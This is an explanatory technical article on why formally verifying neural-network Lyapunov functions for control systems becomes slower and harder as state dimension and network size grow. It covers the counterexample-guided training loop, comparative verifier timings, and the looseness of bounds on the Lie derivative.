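# Why verifying neural Lyapunov functions gets harder as the state dimension grows

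## What is a neural Lyapunov function, and how does the counterexample-guided loop produce one?

A Lyapunov function is a mathematical proof that a system returns to rest. It gives every state of the system a number, much like an energy, which is zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system moves. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the idea in the 1890s, and control engineers still use it to show that a robot, an aircraft or a power grid will recover from a disturbance. A neural Lyapunov function is a Lyapunov function represented by a neural network. Training doesn't guarantee that the network meets these conditions, so a computer has to check them across infinitely many states. That check tends to become slow or impossible as the number of variables describing the system grows.

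### The conditions

The systems in question obey a differential equation, x′ = f(x), where the state x is a list of n numbers and f gives the rate at which each number changes. The state dimension is n. An equilibrium is a state where f is zero, so the system stays there unless disturbed. By convention, the equilibrium is at the origin. It is stable if trajectories that start close enough to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if they also converge to it.

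A pendulum with friction has two state variables, the angle θ from the hanging position and the angular velocity ω. They change according to θ′ = ω and ω′ = −a sin θ − βω, where a measures gravity and β measures friction. The natural candidate for V, which UC Berkeley's *Discussion 2 Lyapunov Stability Solns* also uses, is the energy:

V(θ, ω) = ½ω² + a(1 − cos θ)

Nobody needs to solve the equation of motion to find out how fast V changes. The chain rule gives the answer at each state directly, as the Lie derivative, which is the gradient of V times the vector field f:

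V′(x) = (∂V/∂x₁)·f₁(x) + (∂V/∂x₂)·f₂(x) + … + (∂V/∂xₙ)·fₙ(x)

The sum has one term per state variable. For the pendulum, it is a sin θ · ω + ω · (−a sin θ − βω), which simplifies to −βω², so friction drains the energy.

The conditions, in the form that Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, use, are these. On a chosen region D around the origin:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every x in D other than the origin
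- V′(x) < 0 for every x in D other than the origin

If all of them hold, the origin is asymptotically stable. The pendulum's energy only narrowly fails the last condition. At the top of each swing ω is zero, so V′ is zero too, although the pendulum is not at equilibrium. The weaker condition V′ ≤ 0 still gives stability, but proving convergence then takes a further argument. So even in this textbook case, the obvious physical guess needs some adjustment by hand. Adding a small multiple of ω sin θ to the energy makes V′ strictly negative at every angle short of upright.

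A Lyapunov function also shows which starting states are safe. The sublevel set {V ≤ c} contains all states where V is at most c. If this set is bounded and lies wholly inside D, every trajectory that starts in it stays in it, because V only falls, and converges to the equilibrium. The set is therefore part of the region of attraction. For the pendulum, any c below 2a gives a set of swings with too little energy to go over the top. A trajectory that starts elsewhere in D can leave D even while V is falling. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, therefore treat a proof about a given set of starting states as a separate certificate, which needs a sublevel set that contains those states.

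### Why a network, and what the training loss measures

No general method produces V for nonlinear systems. The standard computational method restricts V to polynomials that are sums of squares, and sometimes none of these works. For example, every trajectory of the system x₁′ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂′ = −x₂ converges to the origin, but Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved in 2011 that the system has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane.

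Networks are more flexible. A network with one hidden layer can match any continuously differentiable function and its first derivatives as closely as one likes on a bounded region. This is a classical theorem, which Liu (2026) builds on in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*. The derivatives matter because V′ is computed from them. The flexibility helps in practice. For an inverted pendulum, Chang and colleagues proved a learned V valid out to a distance of 6 from the equilibrium, while the sum-of-squares method gave an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. Some of that gain may come from the controller, which they trained together with V.

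Training minimises a loss that Chang and colleagues named the Lyapunov risk. Over N sampled states x₁, …, x_N (each now a whole state, no longer one variable) it reads:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V′(xᵢ)) ] + V(0)²

The first term penalises states where V is negative, the second penalises states where V rises along the motion, and the last penalises a nonzero value at the origin. Every Lyapunov function scores zero, but so do some functions that are not Lyapunov functions. For example, the function that is zero everywhere scores zero because it is never negative, never rises and is zero at the origin. Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, add a small offset to the first two terms, so that a candidate has to satisfy the positivity and decrease conditions by a margin.

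No offset cures the deeper trouble, which is that the samples are finite in number and the states are not. The two-variable system above shows how easily a violation slips through. Take as D the disc of radius 100, and suppose that training on 1,000 random states yields V = x₁² + 2400x₂². Its Lie derivative is

V′ = 2x₁²(x₂ − 1) − 4800x₂²

This is negative almost everywhere on the disc, but positive in two slivers near the rim that together make up about 1/14,000 of the area. At the state (99, 2), for instance, it equals +402. A set of 1,000 random samples would miss both slivers more than 90% of the time. The loss would then be zero even though V is not a Lyapunov function on D.

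A fixed number of samples covers the state space more sparsely as the number of state variables grows. Chang and colleagues used 500 sampled states for the pendulum and 1,000 for a model of a hovering ducted fan, which has six state variables. Spread evenly over six dimensions, 1,000 points form a grid with about three points along each axis.

### One round of the loop

Something therefore has to search the gaps. The usual arrangement is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, which Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, traces to work by Solar-Lezama and colleagues in 2006 on the automatic writing of programs. Two pieces of software take turns:

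1. The learner samples states from D and adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent until the conditions hold at all of them.
2. The verifier holds the weights fixed and searches D for a state, other than the origin, where V(x) ≤ 0 or V′(x) ≥ 0.
3. If the verifier finds such a state, a counterexample, the learner adds it to the training data and trains again.
4. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the loop stops and the candidate becomes a certificate.

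In the example, the verifier might return (99, 2). If only the second coefficient of V moves, the new data point forces it from 2400 to just above 2450. The conditions still fail on a thinner sliver closer to the rim, so the next counterexample is close to the last. At 2500 the conditions hold on the whole disc. Abate and colleagues ran their loop on this system and disc, using a network of two neurons that square their inputs, and it finished in three rounds after two counterexamples. They had noticed that single counterexamples tend to come in long runs of nearby points, because the learner corrects each point and little else, so they add 20 random states from around each one.

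The loop has changed little since. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses it with a verifier that splits D into pieces and returns a counterexample from every piece where the candidate fails, which gives the learner more counterexamples per round. On the same two-variable system, one early candidate failed in ten of the sixteen pieces.

The loop is not guaranteed to end. The network may be too small to represent any Lyapunov function for the system, or the verifier may keep finding counterexamples. Abate and colleagues stopped their loop after 100 rounds.

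A verifier is *sound* if every candidate it passes meets the conditions. It is *complete* if it also passes every candidate that meets them, so it raises no false alarms and always reaches a decision. The guarantee on the final answer depends only on soundness. An incomplete verifier wastes time, because the learner retrains on states where nothing was wrong or a good candidate never passes.

SMT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula over real numbers has a solution, differ in whether the violations they report are always real. Abate and colleagues used Z3, which is sound and complete when V and f are polynomials. Chang and colleagues needed to handle sines and tanh, so they used dReal, which works to within a small numerical tolerance. If dReal reports that no violation exists, that is correct, but a violation it reports may be spurious. Yarbrough and colleagues proved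 their method sound and complete, provided it can run for an unlimited number of steps.

A falsifier is a weaker tool. It only hunts for violations, and an empty search proves nothing. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*, use a numerical optimiser in this way during training and keep the formal check for the end. (Chang and colleagues call their dReal step a falsifier, but since it can prove that no violation exists, it is a verifier in the sense used here.)

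### The ball around the equilibrium

Most of these proofs leave out a small ball around the origin. V and V′ are both zero at the origin, and for a typical V both shrink with the square of the distance to it. At a distance of 0.001, V′ may be around minus one millionth, which dReal cannot distinguish from zero at the tolerance of 0.01 that Chang and colleagues used. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) describes how states arbitrarily close to the equilibrium show up as potential counterexamples as a result. Liu also points out that even a network that closely matches a true Lyapunov function may not decrease near the origin, because the margin of decrease vanishes there and a slight error in the gradient can outweigh it.

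So the verifier checks the Lyapunov conditions only at states at least some small distance from the origin. Yarbrough and colleagues give this distance as about 10⁻² for LyZNet and 10⁻⁴ for FOSSIL, which both rely on dReal, and 10⁻⁶ for their own tool.

Even with the ball left out, the check proves that trajectories starting in any sublevel set of V that lies inside D and contains the ball end up near the equilibrium. Outside the ball, V falls at a rate bounded away from zero, so every such trajectory reaches the ball in finite time. It may leave again, but V can never again exceed its largest value on the ball, so the trajectory stays in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The check does not prove convergence to the equilibrium itself. The pendulum provably comes almost to rest, but the proof does not rule out a tiny oscillation that never dies out. Abate and colleagues call this practical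 stability and consider it a weaker result; their exact check of polynomials excludes only the origin. Chang and colleagues regard disturbances inside the ball as physically insignificant, which seems fair for most machines, provided the ball is small compared with the region that matters.

A second, simpler Lyapunov function can close the gap near the equilibrium. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, use the fact that f is almost linear there, so f(x) = Ax + g(x) with g very small. For the linear part, solving the matrix equation PA + AᵀP = −Q, with Q any symmetric positive definite matrix, gives a quadratic Lyapunov function xᵀPx. They then need to show that xᵀPx is still a Lyapunov function on some small ellipsoid when g is included. Both sides of the direct inequality, 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r‖x‖² for a positive constant r, vanish at the origin,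 which is where dReal fails. They replace it with 2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r, where Dg is the matrix of derivatives of g. The left side still vanishes at the origin but the right side does not, which gives the solver a margin there.

The network then only has to show that trajectories reach the ellipsoid, and the quadratic function proves that they converge to the equilibrium from there. The method requires that the linear part of the system converge to the equilibrium on its own. Liu's later paper extends the idea to certain systems where it does not.

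### The first papers and an early warning

Researchers tried neural networks as Lyapunov functions as early as the 1990s, but they relied on simulation and numerical optimisation and gave no proofs. Chang, Roohi and Gao (NeurIPS 2019) put a solver, dReal, inside the training loop. Their four test systems had between two and six state variables. For the larger ones, the ducted fan and a two-link balancing robot, they relaxed the Lyapunov conditions slightly once learning had converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. They also noted that the solver's task is NP-hard, meaning that no known method avoids very long running times in the worst case.

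Abate and colleagues followed in 2020 with the polynomial version. They compared it with the method of Chang and colleagues on four systems, considering only states with no negative variables. Their loop certified such states out to a distance of 100 or more from the origin, while the method of Chang and colleagues timed out beyond a distance of 1. Although none of the systems had more than three state variables, Abate and colleagues warned in their conclusion that their verifier was sensitive to the dimension of the system, and they left scalable verification to future work.

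## How much does verification cost between two and twelve dimensions?

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that verification usually takes longer as the number of state variables grows, but that number alone doesn't determine the time. With most tools, a check that takes seconds or minutes for two state variables takes hours or days for four or six, or never finishes. However, one new tool certified a system with ten state variables in 77 seconds and needed almost an hour for a robot arm with four.

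### Success rates within a fixed time

Zou and colleagues gave two neural tools five hours to find certificates for systems with two, three, six and eight state variables. The tools were FOSSIL 2.0, by Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, and ANLC (Augmented Neural Lyapunov Control), which Grande and colleagues published in 2023 as an extension of the method of Chang and colleagues. Both tools found certificates for some of the two- and three-dimensional systems but for none of the six- or eight-dimensional ones.

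Zou and colleagues also timed single solver calls on one of the six-dimensional systems, where FOSSIL's network had one hidden layer of ten neurons and ANLC's had two such layers. Even with networks this small, a single call can take hours. The solver was much quicker with the short formulas that their own method uses instead of a network. When calls take hours, a tool can complete only a few rounds of the loop in five hours, so it can run out of time before it has much chance to correct a bad candidate.

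These results leave a gap between three and six dimensions. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) helps to fill it with results for barrier certificates, which are closely related to Lyapunov functions. A barrier certificate is a function that proves that trajectories from a set of starting states never reach a set of unsafe states. FOSSIL, which learns and checks barrier certificates in the same kind of loop, succeeded on 95.2% of systems in two dimensions, 73.9% in three, 41.7% in four and 24.3% in five. These percentages do not carry over to Lyapunov functions, which have different conditions to meet. But they come from a range of systems in each dimension, and they suggest that the success rate declines steadily rather than collapsing at a particular dimension.

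### Two verifiers on the same candidates

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers*, timed the check on its own. They trained a controller together with V and used only a falsifier during training, so the verifier had to run just once, at the end. Their verifier was α,β-CROWN, which computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output and splits the state space wherever the bounds are too loose. They ran dReal for comparison. The times are in seconds:

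| System | State dimension | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracking, large steering limit | 2 | 114 | 3.8 |
| Path tracking, small steering limit | 2 | 142 | 3.7 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 | 3.0 |
| Pendulum, large torque limit | 2 | 1,480 | 3.6 |
| Pendulum, small torque limit | 2 | 1,709 | 3.9 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 | 3.9 |
| Cartpole | 4 | no result | 76,443 |
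| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | no time reported | 209,504 (thin band only) |

Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN is 40 to 10,000 times faster in two dimensions, although the smallest speedup in their own timings, on path tracking, is closer to 30 times.

Even with this advantage, verification takes far longer in four dimensions. The state of a cartpole, a cart that balances a pole, consists of two positions and two velocities. Checking it took just over 21 hours, about 20,000 times as long as in two dimensions. The proof covers nearly all of the region that training produced. With V scaled to a maximum of 1, it shows that V decreases wherever V is between 0.0068 and 0.95. The unchecked core, where V is lower, makes up about 0.003% of the region's volume.

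Verifying the quadrotor took 58 hours, and the result is much weaker. Li and colleagues checked only the states where V lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. V falls everywhere in this band, so a trajectory that starts with V below 0.2 cannot cross it to reach higher values. The check also rules out an escape through the edge of the training domain. This proves that the quadrotor stays within a known set of states, but not that it settles into a hover, because the check does not cover how V changes inside the set. A search for violations had found none where V lies between 0.096 and 0.89, a range almost 80,000 times as wide as the verified band.

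Verification took about 4 seconds in two dimensions and 76,443 seconds in four. If each added state variable multiplied the time by the same factor, that factor would be roughly 140, and a full check of the quadrotor would take nearly fifty years. Two or three unrelated systems are a poor basis for a growth law, but the estimate gives some idea of why Li and colleagues checked only the thin band.

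For their other two six-dimensional systems, a small vertical take-off aircraft and a ducted fan, Li and colleagues report only that the falsifier found no violation. Their largest system was a quadrotor flying in three dimensions, with twelve state variables. They simulated more than a million trajectories from the learned region, and all of them converged, but a longer search often still found states where V was rising. So in twelve dimensions training was an obstacle as well as verification, because it often had not produced a true Lyapunov function, even though the controller seemed to work.

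Checking also takes a larger share of the total time as the dimension grows. In two dimensions, training took between 15 and 51 minutes and the check took a few seconds. For the cartpole, training took about two hours and the check took ten times as long.

### An epidemic model from three to ten dimensions

All these comparisons change the system along with the dimension. Yarbrough and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment in November 2026, by testing one family of systems at every size from three to ten state variables. It models an epidemic that spreads among n communities, where xᵢ is the infected share of community i:

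xᵢ′ = −δᵢxᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) · βᵢ · (aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ)

The first term is recovery at rate δᵢ. The second is new infection among healthy people, at a rate that depends on βᵢ and the links aᵢⱼ to other communities. At the equilibrium, nobody is infected.

Every run had a limit of one hour on a 64-core AMD processor with up to 128 GB of memory. FOSSIL used one layer of ten neurons that square their inputs. LyZNet, a tool by Liu and colleagues, used two layers of ten. Yarbrough and colleagues' own tool, Hyperlyve, used three layers of eight ReLU neurons. The times, again in seconds, cover the whole loop, including training, and are averages over the runs that succeeded:

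| State dimension | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 150 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 3.1 | over 3,600 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 112 | not tried | 10.3 |
| 6 | 111 (4 of 5 runs) | not tried | 8.3 |
| 7 | 642 (4 of 5 runs) | not tried | 13 |
| 8 | over 3,600 | not tried | 30 |
| 9 | over 3,600 | not tried | 17 |
| 10 | over 3,600 | not tried | 77 |

FOSSIL's time grows by a factor of about 245 between three and seven dimensions, or roughly fourfold per added variable. The growth is uneven. The time hardly changes from three dimensions to four, jumps 36-fold from four to five, and stays level from five to six, although the six-dimensional average excludes one failed run. If the time kept growing fourfold per variable, eight dimensions would take about 42 minutes, not far below the limit. With the five hours that Zou and colleagues allowed, FOSSIL might well have handled higher dimensions.

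Hyperlyve takes about eleven times as long in ten dimensions as in three, but almost none of the increase comes from verification. Yarbrough and colleagues also timed single checks of finished candidates, which took between 3.2 and 3.4 seconds in every dimension from three to ten. The rest of the time went on training and repeated rounds. On this model, the number of affine pieces of V that Hyperlyve has to check did not grow with the dimension. There were 85 in three dimensions, 256 in six and 107 in ten.

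The times for the epidemic model are a poor guide to those for other systems, as the robot arm shows. The arm has two links, so its state has only four dimensions, two joint angles and two angular velocities. A neural network with four layers of 64 neurons controls it. Hyperlyve took 3,194 seconds for the whole loop and 143 seconds for a single check, both about forty times as long as for the epidemic in ten dimensions. FOSSIL and LyZNet both timed out on the arm. The method of Li and colleagues certified a vanishingly small region in two runs and nothing in the others.

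### Why FOSSIL fails in six dimensions in one study and succeeds in another

Zou and colleagues found that FOSSIL could not certify any six-dimensional system within five hours, while Yarbrough and colleagues found that it usually certified one in under two minutes. The time limit can't explain the difference, because the successful runs had a shorter limit. Network size can't explain it either if Zou and colleagues used ten neurons throughout, as they did when timing single calls. The most likely explanation is the choice of system, because the epidemic model Yarbrough and colleagues used is unusually easy.

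Two communities are enough to see why. Let both recover at rate 1 and infect each other at rate ½, and try V = px₁² + qx₂², a function that FOSSIL's squaring neurons can represent exactly. Its Lie derivative is

V′ = −2px₁² − 2qx₂² + (p + q)x₁x₂ − px₁²x₂ − qx₁x₂²

The last two terms are never positive, because an infected share can't be negative. The first three add up to a negative number whenever neither weight is more than 13 times the other, so the learner can get the weights badly wrong and still produce a certificate. The same reasoning works for any number of communities if the epidemic's linear part is stable. Some weighted sum of squares is then always a Lyapunov function, and so is some weighted sum of the infected shares. The second kind of sum suits Hyperlyve's piecewise-affine networks.

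The region is also conveniently small. Each share lies between 0 and 1, which puts the equilibrium at a corner of the box. In six dimensions, a box from −1 to 1 in every variable would have 64 times the volume.

Yarbrough and colleagues' own results include a case where FOSSIL does worse in a lower dimension. It failed within the hour on the Lorenz system, a model of convection with three state variables, although it used the same ten neurons that had sufficed for the epidemic in seven dimensions. They set the Lorenz system's parameters so that every trajectory converges to the origin:

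x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = ½x − y − xz, z′ = xy − (8/3)z

This system also has Lyapunov functions that are weighted sums of squares, but the learner has to find the weights much more precisely. For V = ax² + by² + cz², the Lie derivative V′ contains the term 2(c − b)xyz. This term grows with the cube of the distance from the origin, while the others grow with the square, so V′ becomes positive somewhere far enough out unless b and c are exactly equal. On a bounded region they need only be close, but the larger the region, the closer they have to be. Gradient descent rarely makes two weights exactly equal, which may be why FOSSIL failed here. FOSSIL can handle seven variables in one system and fail with three in another, so there is no single dimension at which it stops working.

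### What else changes the time

The size of the region can matter as much as the number of variables. Yarbrough and colleagues ran FOSSIL on the two-variable system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function on the whole plane. FOSSIL took 11.6 seconds on a square extending to 10 in each direction, but timed out when they extended the range of x₁ to 100 and left x₂ unchanged. Yet Abate and colleagues had earlier succeeded on a disc of radius 100, using two neurons and Z3 rather than six neurons and dReal.

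Larger networks are also harder to verify, but the size a solver can handle depends on the state dimension. Zou and colleagues put the limit for SMT solvers at about 30 neurons. LyZNet, which uses the SMT solver dReal, has since certified two-dimensional systems with 60 neurons in about three to five minutes, but it failed on the epidemic model in four dimensions with only 20 neurons.

A neural controller also adds to verification time, because the verifier has to bound both the controller and V. FOSSIL took 703 seconds on a pendulum with a small neural controller, longer than it took on the seven-dimensional epidemic model. Hyperlyve's single checks separate the effect of the dynamics from that of the number of pieces. The check took 11.7 seconds for the Lorenz system, whose V had 10,868 pieces, and twelve times as long for the robot arm, whose V had only 3,010. The arm's equations contain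 products of velocities, cosines and the inverse of a matrix that changes with the joint angles, and the verifier had to bound all of this, as well as the controller, on every piece.

Some of the variation has no obvious cause. dReal took 345 times as long on the Van der Pol oscillator as on path tracking with the large steering limit, although both systems have two variables. Path tracking had the larger training domain, and its equations contain sines, cosines and a fraction, while the oscillator's are polynomials apart from the controller. Details of the learned networks, such as how close V′ comes to zero, probably matter here. They may also explain the uneven times in the epidemic results. When Yarbrough and colleagues gave Hyperlyve's finished candidates to α,β-CROWN, it took 140 seconds in five dimensions, 22 seconds in six and more than an hour in seven.

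Verification times from different studies are hard to compare even for the same method, because they may not include the same steps. Li and colleagues report checks of 3 to 4 seconds in two dimensions. Yarbrough and colleagues ran the same method on other two-dimensional systems and recorded 152 and 200 seconds for certification. Those times probably include the second stage of training, which took Li and colleagues between 98 and 225 seconds.

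The tools also prove different things. FOSSIL and Hyperlyve check an entire given box, while LyZNet and the method of Li and colleagues search for a region of attraction and certify it. For the epidemic, a proof on the box covers every starting state in it, because infected shares stay between 0 and 1. The robot arm can leave its box, which extends only π/8 (about 0.39) from the equilibrium in each variable, so the proof gives a region of attraction only where a sublevel set of V fits inside the box.

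An empty cell in these tables means that a method was not tested, not that it failed. Yarbrough and colleagues did not try LyZNet on the epidemic model beyond four dimensions because it had already timed out. They left out the method of Li and colleagues because it can't handle a region with the equilibrium at its corner. They also did not run Hyperlyve on the cartpole or the planar quadrotor, the two systems that took α,β-CROWN 21 and 58 hours. The evidence for Hyperlyve's success in ten dimensions therefore comes only from the epidemic model.

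## Why does the Lie derivative become harder to bound as the network and the system grow?

Proving that V′ is negative is usually the harder part of verification, because V′ combines the network's gradient with the system's equations. The verifier computes a proven upper bound on V′ over a region of states. If the bound is negative, the decrease condition holds on the whole region. If it is positive, V′ may be positive somewhere in the region, or the bound may just be too loose.

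Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) verify barrier functions, which involve the same derivative, in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. They name network size and system dimension as separate constraints on the check. Increasing either one makes the formula for V′ longer and tends to loosen the bounds on it.

### How the formula grows

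Take a network with one hidden layer of m tanh neurons. Neuron j computes a weighted sum of the state variables, zⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼₙxₙ + bⱼ, and outputs tanh(zⱼ). Up to a constant, V is a weighted sum of these outputs:

V(x) = a₁ tanh(z₁) + … + aₘ tanh(zₘ)

The slope of tanh at zⱼ is sⱼ = 1 − tanh²(zⱼ), so the chain rule gives

∂V/∂xᵢ = a₁s₁w₁ᵢ + … + aₘsₘwₘᵢ

Multiplying this by fᵢ and adding up over all the state variables gives the Lie derivative:

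V′(x) = Σⱼ Σᵢ aⱼwⱼᵢ · sⱼ(x) · fᵢ(x)

The double sum contains m times n products, each of one activation slope and one component of the vector field. A network of width 10 has 20 products in two dimensions, 60 in six and 100 in ten. Each slope also depends on every state variable, so for this network state variables appear 10n² times in the fully written-out formula, not counting those inside f.

A second hidden layer makes the formula much longer. Vertovec and colleagues write the gradient as a product of matrices, one per layer, each built from that layer's slopes and weights. Multiplying the matrices out gives one term for every path from a state variable through one neuron in each layer. Two layers of ten neurons give 100n terms, each containing two slopes. The slope of a neuron in the later layer depends on all ten neurons in the earlier one, and each of those depends on all n state variables.

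A computer can avoid writing any of this out by calculating each neuron's value once and reusing it wherever it occurs. The resulting steps form a computation graph. To get V′, the computer multiplies f by the first layer's weights, scales the results by that layer's slopes, and repeats this for the next layer. For two layers of ten neurons each, computing V′ takes 20n + 250 multiplications, not counting those for f.

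| Size of V′, without counting f | n = 2 | n = 6 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 10: products | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| One layer of 10: mentions of state variables | 40 | 360 | 1,000 |
| Two layers of 10: products | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Two layers of 10: mentions of state variables | 4,400 | 39,600 | 110,000 |
| Two layers of 10: multiplications in the shared graph | 290 | 370 | 450 |

The written-out formula grows 25-fold when the dimension rises from two to ten, while the shared graph grows by just over 50%. A verifier that works through the graph layer by layer doesn't need the written-out formula.

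If the neurons square their inputs, as in FOSSIL's runs on the epidemic model, a network with one hidden layer is a quadratic polynomial however many neurons it has. If f is cubic, V′ then has degree 4. After collecting like terms, a polynomial of degree 4 in n variables has at most (n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4)/24 terms, which is 15 for two variables, 210 for six and 1,001 for ten. Extra neurons don't raise these limits, but a second squaring layer raises the degree of V′ to 6 and the limits to 28, 924 and 8,008 terms.

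The conditions in the sum-of-squares method grow in the same way. Zou and colleagues tried the method on a system with six state variables and quadratic equations, using a quadratic V. To prove that V decreases near the equilibrium rather than everywhere, the method has to add another polynomial to the condition. They report that the condition then contained hundreds of terms and that their solver could not handle it.

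### Why the bounds get looser

The simplest bounding methods compute with ranges and treat each appearance of a variable as a separate variable. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0. But subtracting the range [0, 1] from itself gives [−1, 1], because the calculation allows one x to be 1 while the other is 0. This dependency problem affects bounds on V′ because the same state variables appear in both the slopes and f. The shared graph does not remove the problem. Each neuron appears only once in the graph, but its value feeds into many later steps, and a method that passes on only ranges does not keep track of the fact that those steps use the same value.

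An example shows how the problem worsens with dimension. Let V = x₁² + … + xₙ² and let f(x) = −x + Sx. The matrix S has zeros on its diagonal and 1 or −1 everywhere else, and it is skew-symmetric, meaning that the entry in row i and column j is the negative of the entry in row j and column i. The −x part pulls every state towards the origin. The Sx part moves states around without changing their distance from the origin, so in two dimensions the trajectories spiral inwards. The Lie derivative is

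V′ = −2(x₁² + … + xₙ²) + (2xᵢxⱼ − 2xᵢxⱼ, added up over all pairs of variables)

The terms for each pair cancel, so V′ = −2V, where V is the squared distance from the origin. This holds in every dimension, so the system itself does not become less stable as n grows.

Now consider the box in which every variable lies between 0.5 and 0.6. The true maximum of V′ there is −0.5n. A method that bounds each term on its own finds that each −2xᵢ² is at most −0.5. For each pair, it finds that 2xᵢxⱼ is at most 0.72 and that −2xᵢxⱼ is at most −0.5. Together these come to 0.22, although the true total is zero. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the upper bound on V′ is

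−0.5n + 0.11n(n−1)

The true decrease grows in proportion to n, but the error grows roughly in proportion to n². The bound is still negative with five variables. With six or more it is positive, so the method can no longer prove that V decreases on this box, even though V decreases everywhere.

How loose the bound is also depends on how the verifier does the calculation. This table gives the upper bounds on V′ that three methods produce on the same box:

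| n | True maximum | Each term separately | Ranges for gradient and f, then multiplied | Linear bounds on products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | −0.78 | −0.88 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −3 | +0.3 | −1.32 to −0.66 | −2.79 |
| 10 | −5 | +4.9 | 0 to +2.2 | −4.45 |

In the fourth column, the verifier finds the range of each component of the gradient and of f, then multiplies the ranges. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) follows the same order, computing one set that contains all the gradients on a region and another that contains all the values of f. With plain ranges, the result depends on the signs in S, but the six-variable case passes and the ten-variable case fails whatever those signs are.

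The last column uses linear bounds, which are functions of the state rather than single numbers. Vertovec and colleagues bound products this way, with a method known as McCormick relaxation. In the version they use, the upper bound on a product of two quantities u and v is the product's tangent plane at the centre of their ranges, plus a margin:

uv ≤ u₀v + v₀u − u₀v₀ + ¼ · (width of u's range) · (width of v's range)

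Here u₀ and v₀ are the midpoints of the two ranges. The tangent planes capture how each product changes with the state, so when the verifier adds the planes, opposing terms still cancel and only the margins accumulate. In the example, each component of f depends on all n variables, so its range widens as n grows, and the margins add up to 0.005n². That is small enough for the check to succeed on this box with up to 98 variables.

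Linear bounds work this well only on small boxes, because the margin grows with the square of the box's width. If every variable ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 instead, the upper bound on V′ is +0.5n², which is positive even for a single variable, although the true maximum is still −0.5n. The verifier then has to split the box, which shrinks the margins but creates more boxes to check.

The example is also easier to bound than a neural network. Its gradient and vector field are both linear, so the only error comes from multiplying them. In a tanh network, the verifier also has to bound the tanh slopes and multiply them across layers, and errors from one layer widen the ranges in the next. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty of verifying larger systems with α,β-CROWN to these multiplications. They say that linear bounds fit products poorly, so even the strongest tools are hard to scale to higher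 dimensions. Yarbrough and colleagues likewise say that joint bounds on V and f loosen rapidly over a whole domain, which forces the verifier to split the domain many times.

Simplifying the formula before bounding it could have removed the problem in the example, because the opposing terms cancel exactly. Short symbolic candidates can often be simplified this way, but a tanh network generally can't. A trained network may closely match x₁² + … + xₙ², so that large positive and negative contributions to V′ nearly cancel at every state. But these contributions come from different neurons with different weights, so algebra can't remove them from the formula.

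### More layers at a fixed dimension

To see the effect of the network alone, one has to keep the system the same. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, did this for the two-dimensional Van der Pol oscillator. They trained networks of three sizes and checked each with dReal on a laptop. They also trained each size in three ways: by penalising errors in an equation that the ideal V satisfies, by fitting values of V from simulated trajectories, and by combining the equation with a small amount of simulated data. The table gives the verification times in seconds, with the certified share of the true region of attraction in brackets:

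| Hidden layers | Weights and biases | Equation | Simulated data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 neurons | 151 | 24 (87.2%) | 46 (84.9%) | 31 (87.5%) |
| 2 of 30 neurons | 1,051 | 538 (91.6%) | 3,207 (92.5%) | 842 (94.2%) |
| 3 of 10 neurons | 261 | 8,416 (93.4%) | 51,301 (95.0%) | 24,533 (96.3%) |

With the state dimension unchanged, adding a third layer of ten neurons raised the time from 24 seconds to more than two hours (about 350-fold) for networks trained on the equation, and from 46 seconds to more than 14 hours (about 1,100-fold) for those trained on simulated data.

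The deeper networks also certified larger regions, which makes the check harder. The ideal V in this method rises towards 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, and its rate of decrease along trajectories is proportional to (1 − V²) times the squared distance from the equilibrium. V therefore hardly decreases near the edge, and the verifier needs very precise bounds to prove the decrease. Vertovec and colleagues saw the same effect with barrier functions. Their method had to split the state space most finely where the quantity it was checking was close to zero.

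But the larger region can't be the whole explanation. For the Van der Pol system, verification took 842 seconds and certified 94.2% of the region when the network had two layers of 30 neurons and was trained on both the equation and data. It took ten times as long to certify slightly less, 93.4%, with the three-layer network trained on the equation alone. Liu and colleagues found a similar difference on another two-variable system, where they trained both networks the same way. Verification took 295 seconds with two layers of 30 and 2,990 seconds with three layers of 10, and the certified regions had almost exactly the same volume.

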